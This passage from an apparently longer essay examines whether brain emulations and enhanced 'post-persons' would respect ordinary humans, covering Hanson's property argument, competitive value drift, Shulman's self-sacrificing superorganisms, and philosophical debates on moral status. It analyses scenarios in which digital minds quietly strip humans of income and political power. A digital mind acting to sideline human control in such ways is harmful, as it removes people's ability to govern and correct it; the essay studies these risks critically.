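Hanson's main reason is that taking property from one group threatens everyone else's. In the 1994 article, he argues that short people don't kill all the tall people because they know blond people might be next, and nobody could say where it would end. Short people also have tall friends. Revolts happen more often between groups that live apart, so he advises humans to let uploads live, work, lend and borrow among them, and not to banish them or treat them as property.

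The comparison with retired people leaves out some of what protects them. Young workers expect to be old one day, and many love somebody who already is. No em will ever become an ordinary human again. The first ems would have human families, but a copy made a century later might know of those families only through old memories. Hanson himself expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect.

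Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* objects that very clever uploads would find some way to take the humans' income. They could do this without a revolt, by changing the tax rules, issuing new shares, or selling humans investments too complex for them to understand. Each step might be legal, so it would not alarm other property owners the way a massacre of one group, such as tall people, would.

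The speed of ems would make human property claims even harder to protect. Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. A woman who hoped to live on her shares for another 40 years would need the ems to respect her claim for 40,000 years of their own experience. No human legal system has lasted a tenth as long. Ems might be more stable than human societies, but they would have to be much more stable to protect her claim for that long.

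Property also protects only people who have some. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes argues that most people have little confidence that they would gain from a boom that made their labour worthless, and he wants a guaranteed basic income. Hanson replies that the deserving poor would be hard to identify, since a tax on copies would take money from billions of very poor uploads and give it to much richer humans. In 1994, however, he had recommended such a tax if voters insisted on doing something.

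Humans would keep a basic income only while they had enough political power to defend it. *Uploading*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that each clan, meaning a person and all of that person's copies, should share a single vote. A thousand clans would then have only a thousand votes, and humans could easily outvote them. That would work well at first, but later, billions of copies who produced nearly everything would have almost no say in how they were governed, and they might reasonably stop accepting that.

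### Ten per cent against twelve

Competition could change a population's values even if nobody stole anything or edited themselves. Suppose two groups of upgraded minds start equal in size. One spends part of its income looking after ordinary humans and grows 10% per period. The other spends nothing on them and grows 12%.

| Periods | Size of the kinder group, starting from 1 | Its share of the total |
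|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 117 | 29% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 14% |
| 200 | 190 million | 2.7% |

In an economy that doubled every month, the first hundred periods would take about 14 months.

In the table, the kinder group loses nearly all its influence, but it never shrinks. After 100 periods it is almost 14,000 times its original size and could easily support every human alive. Its small share would be a problem only if the groups were competing for something that could not grow, such as land, sunlight or votes. If the energy supply is fixed, a group that can get only 14% of it may have to choose between its own members and the humans it supports.

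The two-point gap is also an assumption. Kindness could make a group more trustworthy to trade with, and if the gains from trade outweighed the resources spent on kindness, the gap in the table would reverse. People already prefer to deal with firms that treat others decently. But the doubt about Moravec's Exes applies here too, since a group's reputation with its trading partners need not depend on how it treats ordinary humans.

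### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman suggests that superorganisms might grow fastest. He defines these as groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. The group could also try a thousand ways of training the same mind, keep the best result and delete the others. Emulations that wanted to go on living would object to these practices and so would fall behind.

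These groups' willingness to die would make them dangerous in a conflict. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own people. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could restore its losses from saved copies, so it might consider the attack worthwhile.

Members of a superorganism would be extremely unselfish towards one another, but that is no reason to expect them to be kind to anyone else. Worker ants die for their own colony, but they also kill ants from neighbouring colonies. A superorganism might be the most reliable protector ordinary humans could have if its members' shared aims included human welfare, but otherwise their selflessness would only make it a stronger rival.

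Competition would also put pressure on what upgraded minds value. Shulman argues that if some alteration raises output but carries a risk of insanity or changed values, groups that refuse it may fall below subsistence, so nearly everyone ends up adopting it. *Technology will destroy human nature* compares this to an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who let a virus's RNA copy itself in a dish that supplied everything it needed. The strands that copied fastest took over, and after 74 generations a sequence of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220, losing everything it did not need for copying. Upgraded minds might similarly lose their love of music or of ordinary humans.

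The comparison exaggerates the speed of change, because random mutation can easily shorten a strand of RNA, while a brain's parts depend on each other in ways nobody yet understands. Hanson thinks this complexity would stop ems from losing any major human capacity, although they might become less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. Concern for people outside the group could similarly weaken without disappearing.

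Hanson also doubts that superorganisms would take over. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that families and small teams often share values closely while nations rarely do, which suggests that values get harder to keep aligned as groups grow. Copies who specialise in different jobs would grow less alike, and it may not be possible to merge what they have learned into one mind. He thinks contracts and property would bring most of the gains of a superorganism. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests another obstacle, that a copy would usually still want to survive because it is surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. This matters less if every copy starts fresh from the same saved state.

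This disagreement matters to ordinary humans because Hanson's case for their safety is that the copies need property law for themselves. A superorganism would not need law to keep the peace among its own members, so it would have one less reason to preserve a system that also protects humans. It would still need some agreement with other superorganisms, but that agreement could easily leave humans out.

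### Whether coordination could stop the race

Competition changes values only if nobody restrains it. In the example of the two groups, a tax of about 1.8% of the faster group's wealth each period would slow its growth to 10% and keep the shares equal indefinitely. The rate is low, but someone would have to collect the tax from every group on Earth and eventually beyond it.

Shulman thinks emulations might be unusually good at policing treaties. Two rival powers could form joint inspection teams of trusted copies from each side. The teams could inspect anything they liked, because they would send out only short public messages and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any secrets they had seen. Returning to that state would also undo any drift in their values. If the system spread to every power, it would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority at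 the top that can stop destructive competition everywhere.

This addresses drift better than any other proposal because it does not rely on each mind to repair itself. But it works equally well for any values. Shulman accepts that the same methods could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", with one loyal copy to watch every resident.

Others think the measures needed to control these changes would be too severe or would fail. Hughes favours strong regulation to slow the change down. Hanson replies that avoiding selection among uploads would require very tight limits on how many copies anyone could make, with population controls far harsher than China's. *The Age of Em* adds that this would require global coordination and extensive surveillance. Sotala hopes that a singleton might work but expects every such attempt to fail.

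Shulman also warns that competition might make the emulations' values quite inhuman before they manage to cooperate, and a singleton would then preserve those values. He therefore suggests putting most of the effort into carefully selecting and testing the first emulations, so that any later authority starts from people who are recognisably decent.

Decent people also have blind spots. A kind man in 1750 might have seen nothing wrong with slavery, and a billion copies of his mind from that year, reset every evening, would go on accepting it. For the copies to learn better, someone would have to let their values change and decide which changes were improvements.

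## Whether upgraded minds would owe ordinary humans equal regard

An upgraded mind could start neglecting ordinary humans without becoming less kind. It might think carefully about ethics and conclude, rightly or wrongly, that they matter less than it does.

What a mind feels for others is different from what it owes them. A man may love his dog far more than a stranger across town and still think that firefighters should save the stranger first. He thinks the stranger has more moral status, which is the standing that makes a being's interests count in their own right. Philosophers of enhancement use the term "post-person" for a hypothetical being with higher moral status than persons. Whether an upgraded mind would be a post-person depends on what gives anyone moral status, and being clever would not be enough by itself.

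### A threshold or a scale

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks moral status depends on crossing a threshold. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, explains that Buchanan follows Immanuel Kant in defining a person as a being who can act for reasons, answer for what she does and hold others to account. A brilliant judge and a slow-witted juror can both do these things, so they have the same status. A sheep cannot, so it has a lower status, although its suffering still matters.

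Alternatively, moral status could rise with a being's capacities. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends such a view about animals. According to Lloyd, Kagan thinks it is worse for a human to suffer a harm than for a dog or a cow to suffer an equally severe one. Lloyd argues that our intuitions support this less than they seem to. Those intuitions are hard to check, because it takes effort to imagine equal harms. A person with a broken leg, for example, may also lose wages and worry about the rent.

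If moral status rose with reasoning ability, a judge who reasons better than a juror would count for more than the juror, which hardly anyone believes. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) says he knows of nobody who thinks that protection from being sacrificed rises in proportion to capacity.

*Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* argues that any threshold of mental ability is arbitrary, because a tiny difference between two beings on either side of it would make an enormous difference to how others may treat them. Some humans would also fall below the threshold. McMahan, in *Challenges to Human Equality*, asks how all humans can be equals when some have psychological capacities no higher than those of certain animals. Babies and people with severe dementia cannot be held responsible for what they do, and most people would be horrified by a theory that gave these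 humans the same status as sheep.

### Why more ability might not mean more status

Buchanan argued in 2009 that improving a person's practical reasoning would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". This is reassuring for ordinary humans because it implies that enhanced people would not have a higher moral status. On this view, moral status is like a driving licence, which is the same for someone who barely passes the test as for someone who gets a perfect score.

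Buchanan also pointed out that nobody can say what would qualify a mind for a higher status. We can easily imagine a mind that reads a dictionary in minutes, but it is hard to see why this ability should entitle it to anything. He conceded that this might be a failure of imagination, but thought the claim of a higher status was unconvincing until someone described what would qualify a mind for it.

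McMahan finds it hard to deny that far more capable beings would stand above us, because humans place themselves above animals for what looks like the same kind of reason. He writes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult. When asked why, they usually mention self-consciousness or the ability to act for reasons. If these capacities justify the difference in treatment, then beings who exceeded us in them by more than we exceed chimpanzees seem to have an equally good case for a higher status than ours.

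One argument for equal regard is that being human is what counts morally. McMahan replies that many people accept killing human embryos and fetuses in circumstances where they would not accept killing adults, so being human cannot be all that counts. The argument also would not reliably help ordinary humans, because upgraded minds might differ from us so much that they formed a new species. It would be odd if what they owed us depended on whether biologists classified them as one.

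McMahan partly agrees with Buchanan. He suspects that having more of an existing capacity would not be enough for a higher moral status, but points out that human self-consciousness seems to have emerged from improvements to capacities that animals already had. Further improvements might produce something equally new. He suggests, for example, a mind that could directly experience what others were feeling while still reflecting on it from its own point of view. That capacity would be morally relevant in a way that faster reading is not. But it would be a poor reason for neglecting others, because a mind that felt the pain of the people it sacrificed would have an unusually good reason to stop sacrificing them.

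McMahan finds the idea of a single threshold, with humans just above it and every animal below, "too congenial to be true", though he admits that his speculations prove nothing. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further and argues that people who accept a threshold between animals and persons must also accept a higher one for radically enhanced persons.

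The philosopher David DeGrazia argues that post-persons would have as much justification for placing themselves above persons as persons have for placing themselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, points out that this presupposes that Buchanan is wrong to treat all persons as equals. An upgraded mind would still be a person, so if all persons are equal, it would be our equal. But Buchanan's critics can fairly ask how he knows that *all* persons are equal, since his experience is only of human ones.

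Someone who wants to be safe from upgraded minds could give up the idea that a threshold in moral status separates humans from animals. If every being that can feel has the same status, no upgrade can raise a mind above the rest. But chickens would then have the same status as people, and humans would need a different argument to justify eating them.

### A fourth level

Agar agrees with McMahan that a higher moral status is possible, and thinks it likely. He distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Past a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's status. Past a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference, but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Intermediate students vary considerably in ability but get the same lessons, and a student who improves enough moves up. Human equality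 fits a weak threshold as well as a strong one, because all humans might fall within one class.

Agar also answers Buchanan's complaint that nobody can describe the higher class. If belonging to it requires a certain way of reasoning, then anyone who properly understood that requirement could reason that way and would already belong. Ordinary humans should therefore expect to be unable to describe the class, whether or not it exists.

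He argues that a moral status above that of persons probably exists. Rocks have no status, sheep have some and persons have more. Practical reasoning seems to have no upper limit, so it could keep improving endlessly beyond the human range. He thinks it would be surprising if the small range we know contained three levels and the rest contained none.

Agar compares his argument with the search for intelligent life on other planets, which extrapolates from a single inhabited planet, and says that his is stronger because it has three cases. But one of the three is the status of things that do not matter in their own right, which leaves two. Each step up in status also involves a new kind of capacity. Sheep, unlike rocks, can feel, and persons, unlike sheep, can give reasons. The pattern suggests that a further step would need another new kind of capacity, which is McMahan's point, and enhancing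 existing capacities might never produce one. Humans also judged that sheep have a lower status, rather than observing it as astronomers observe planets, and they benefit from that judgement.

The same problem affects Agar's advice about whom to believe. He thinks that if sincere and much cleverer beings concluded that they had a higher status, we should defer to them, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But mathematicians gain nothing if he believes them, whereas an upgraded mind would benefit from concluding that it had a right to use ordinary humans. Its sincerity wouldn't rule out bias, because people often sincerely believe conclusions that suit them.

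### A fire and six strangers

Suppose a firefighter can save either one post-person or five ordinary humans from a burning building. All six are strangers to her. If saved, the post-person would live another 10,000 years and each human another 40.

Views differ on how much the post-person counts. McMahan offers tentative figures for when killing is justified. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about 1,000 others from murder. He finds it plausible that saving only 900 or 950 of his "supra-persons" might justify killing one of us, while killing one of them might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 of us. On the highest figure, one supra-person counts as much as two ordinary humans. Different rules may apply to killing and rescuing, so these figures are only a rough guide to the fire case.

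One way to compare minds is by Hibbard's count of the people each can know well. On this scale, a mind that knew two billion people would have ten million times the human capacity. A scale with much smaller gaps might place humans at 1 and add 1 for every tenfold increase, which would put the same mind at 8.

| How the firefighter counts | The post-person | The five humans together | Whom she should save |
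|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, counting lives | 1 | 5 | The five |
| One threshold, counting years of life | 10,000 | 200 | The post-person |
| A second threshold, worth two humans | 2 | 5 | The five |
| A scale in proportion to capacity | 10,000,000 | 5 | The post-person |
| A scale that adds 1 for each tenfold increase | 8 | 5 | The post-person |

The second row suggests that equal status would not be enough to protect ordinary humans. A year of the post-person's life counts exactly as much as a year of anyone else's, and the five still burn. In *The perils of post persons*, Robert Sparrow argues that views that base status on interests rather than reasoning can easily favour beings with more or stronger interests, so he does not see why such views should comfort us.

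Counting lives avoids this result, and it has some merit, since each of the five has only one life to lose. But few people count only lives. Many would save one child over two people of 95. Ordinary humans who accept that reasoning among themselves would find it hard to object when a firefighter applies it to them.

Backup copies would change the answer again. If a backup preserves the person, the post-person loses only the memories formed since the last copy, perhaps a day's worth. The firefighter should then save the five on nearly every way of counting. The exception is the proportional scale, on which one day for the post-person matters as much as ten million days, or about 27,000 years, of human life. That scale implies that the firefighter should let five people die to save one day of memories, so it is probably wrong.

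### From rescue to sacrifice

The firefighter does not harm the people she leaves behind. Agar is more worried that post-persons could be entitled to use ordinary humans for their own benefit. He assumes that they would never do anything to a human that morality forbids, but he fears that morality would forbid much less than it does now.

Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few people in a supreme emergency. Agar's example is sending a few workers to their deaths to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. Such emergencies are rare, so ordinary humans would lose little by being the first choice for sacrifice in them. "Supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice would bring a large benefit, are far more common. Researchers are not allowed to kill a person to cure a disease, however many patients the cure would help, but they do kill monkeys. Agar suggests that if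 post-persons had diseases of their own, their human ancestors would be ideal experimental subjects.

Whether ordinary humans would stay protected depends on why researchers may not kill a person to find a cure. One explanation is that she can reason and answer for her actions. She would still have that ability after post-persons arrived, so she would still be protected. The other is that nobody has a higher moral status than she does. In that case, she would lose her protection once a post-person existed, even though she had not changed.

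Agar prefers the second explanation because, in every known case where one being has higher moral status than another, the higher may use the lower. People feed carrots to rabbits and test drugs on monkeys. But carrots and monkeys also lack practical reason, so these cases fit the first explanation equally well. Telling the two explanations apart would require a being that could reason and argue for itself but had lower status than another, and no one has ever encountered one. The first explanation also seems closer to what a woman strapped to a laboratory table would say. She would object that she had refused, and would be unlikely to mention that she belonged to the highest class of beings.

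The philosopher Thomas Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in moral status might matter only in emergencies. Agar answers that the known gaps in status are all large, and that introductory and intermediate Spanish classes teach quite different things even when the best beginner is nearly as good as the worst intermediate student. Schools can reasonably divide students this way, but when those placed in the lower group could be used in laboratory experiments, treating nearly equal individuals so differently is a good example of the arbitrariness that critics of thresholds object to.

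Agar concludes that nobody should create post-persons. As in his wager about uploading, he argues from a danger that nobody can rule out. He compares it with climate change, where a moderate chance of disaster is reason enough to cut emissions. Post-persons' needs would come before ours, but nobody is obliged to create post-persons, and without them there would be no such needs to meet.

### Whether the losses would be repaid

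Agar doubts that post-persons would more than make up for the harm by curing human diseases along with their own. Experiments on rhesus monkeys have helped doctors to treat Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list. He likewise expects ordinary humans to benefit only after post-persons have everything they need.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, points out a mistake in Agar's comparison, which assumes that post-persons never mistreat anyone, whereas humans mistreat animals all the time. A fair comparison would be with a world in which people treated animals only in ways that morality allows. Monkeys might do quite well in that world, especially if morality required people to compensate them. This is a good objection. Agar could still worry that real upgraded minds would treat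 us about as well as we treat monkeys, but he had deliberately set that worry aside.

Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if ordinary humans ended up worse off. He asks us to imagine an observer with godlike powers who must decide whether to add people to a world that has all of today's animals but no humans. The people would make life worse for the animals but would often have rich lives. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that adding them would be wrong. Creating post-persons could likewise be right, since they might have much richer lives than ours.

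Ingmar Persson, who had argued alongside Julian Savulescu that people need moral enhancement, makes a similar charge in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013). He accepts that post-persons are possible, but argues that something can be bad for ordinary humans without being bad overall, and that Agar does not show that their losses would exceed the post-persons' gains. If 100 humans each lost 1 unit of well-being and ten post-persons each gained 20, the total would rise by 100, even if a unit counted the same for both groups. Agar says his argument appeals to consequences, so he ought to count all of them.

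Persson and Douglas are right that Agar considers only one side. But weighing total gains against total losses is not enough, because that test would also allow researchers to kill one healthy person to cure a thousand. Ordinary humans could accept that the world had improved on balance and still complain that other people had made it worse for *them* without asking. The animals in Douglas's story have the same complaint, which human readers can more easily overlook because their own species gains.

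Douglas adds that people who turned themselves into post-persons would benefit too, provided they kept their identities. If Eric Olson is right that scan-and-copy kills the patient, people upgraded that way would not get this benefit.

### What the enhanced would still owe

The American philosopher Ronald Sandler thinks that enhancing some people would not change anyone else's moral status. In the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011), he argues that a being's status depends on its own capacities and relationships, so ordinary humans would keep their status as long as they kept those capacities and relationships. He told a reporter, in Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?*, that anyone who had been enhanced would "still have to care about me". The reporter found this hard to dispute, but found it even harder to believe that enhanced people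 would actually care.

The article traces the idea to *Transhumanism, Human Dignity, and Moral Status*, which Sandler wrote with John Basl. But Sandler and Basl mainly defend enhanced people against the claim that adding technology to themselves makes them lose their human dignity. They reply that dignity probably rests either on psychological capacities or on relationships such as mutual care and cooperation, and that an enhanced person could have both. If upgraded and ordinary people have dignity for the same reasons, each owes the other the respect that goes with it.

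That conclusion is safer if status rests on capacities, because an upgraded mind's better reasoning would not reduce an ordinary person's ability to reason. Relationships, however, depend on both parties, and an upgraded mind could stop cooperating with that person or caring about them. If the person's status came from those relationships, they could lose it because the upgraded mind had lost interest.

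A reader of Sandler's essay imagined scientists raising most chickens to the level of chimpanzees. The remaining chickens would have the same status as before, but they would come last whenever food was short. Sandler agreed that their treatment might rightly change, and compared the case to population growth, which reduces everyone's share of a fixed supply without wronging anyone. But he added that it is wrong to deliberately create a situation in which some beings have to be sacrificed for others. Agar could fully agree, since he thinks people who create post-persons would be doing exactly this.

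### Equal worth without a vote

Even if upgraded minds and ordinary humans had fully equal status, that would not settle how upgraded minds should treat humans. Sandler points out that dogs and dolphins may both be due compassion, but taking a dolphin for a walk would not be compassionate. Adults likewise think a child's life is worth as much as their own, but still do not let her vote, sign a contract or refuse to go to school.

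Hibbard expected upgraded minds to treat ordinary adults in this way, and he collected legal precedents for treating people differently because of their mental ability. Besides the separate rules for children and animals, he lists three:

- In 2002, in *Atkins v. Virginia*, the US Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disabilities is cruel and unusual punishment.
- In many places, the law does not hold people responsible for a crime if a mental defect kept them from understanding that it was wrong.
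- In the first half of the twentieth century, the United States and other countries sterilised people with intellectual disabilities by force.

The first two protect people and the third was an atrocity, but all three start from the idea that some people understand less than others. Officials who thought they knew better took away people's most basic control over their own bodies. In a comment on Sandler's essay, Wendell Wallach notes that Justice Holmes felt free to argue for compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Holmes was one of the most admired judges in the country, so intelligence and high office are not much of a safeguard against such abuse.

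The protective rules also carry a risk. An upgraded mind might decide that ordinary humans understand too little about the effects of their actions to deserve blame. On Buchanan's view, people have their high status because others can hold them to account, so excusing humans from everything, however merciful it sounds, would treat them as less than persons.

The comparison with children is weaker than Hibbard suggests. Democracies set a minimum requirement for voting, usually an age, and give one vote to everyone who meets it, however intelligent other voters are. On that principle, ordinary adults would keep their votes after others upgraded their minds, because they would still understand as much as they did before.

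Upgraded minds could still raise the minimum. Suppose they rebuilt the roads for cars that react in a thousandth of a second. Human drivers would then endanger everyone, even if they drove as well as before, and banning them would be reasonable. If upgraded minds rebuilt the economy so that only they could follow it, they could make the same case for excluding humans from decisions about it. It would then matter a great deal who had agreed to the rebuilding.

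Children also gain rights as they grow up. Wallach imagines a teenager who speeds up the development of her reasoning and self-control and then sues for the right to drive, drink and vote. Upgraded minds could similarly restore the vote to any ordinary human who upgraded, but people who wanted to keep their own brains would have to give up their citizenship.

People can exercise some rights with much less understanding than they would need to run an economy. Few patients know the chemistry of the drugs they take, but doctors explain the risks in plain words and let them refuse. An upgraded mind could likewise explain the risks of decisions about a person's body, home and family and let her refuse, and if it accepted her as its equal, it would have no good excuse not to.

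A claim to vote on larger matters needs a further argument. For centuries, men who said they cared about their wives governed without asking them, and wrote laws that gave a wife's property to her husband. Others tend to misjudge what people without a vote want. This argument is weaker against a mind that knew billions of people well, because such a mind might predict their wishes better than an election could reveal them. If it kept to Hibbard's bargain, it would also want those wishes to come true. But a vote also lets people dismiss a ruler who has stopped caring about them, and even accurate predictions of their wishes would not give them that power.
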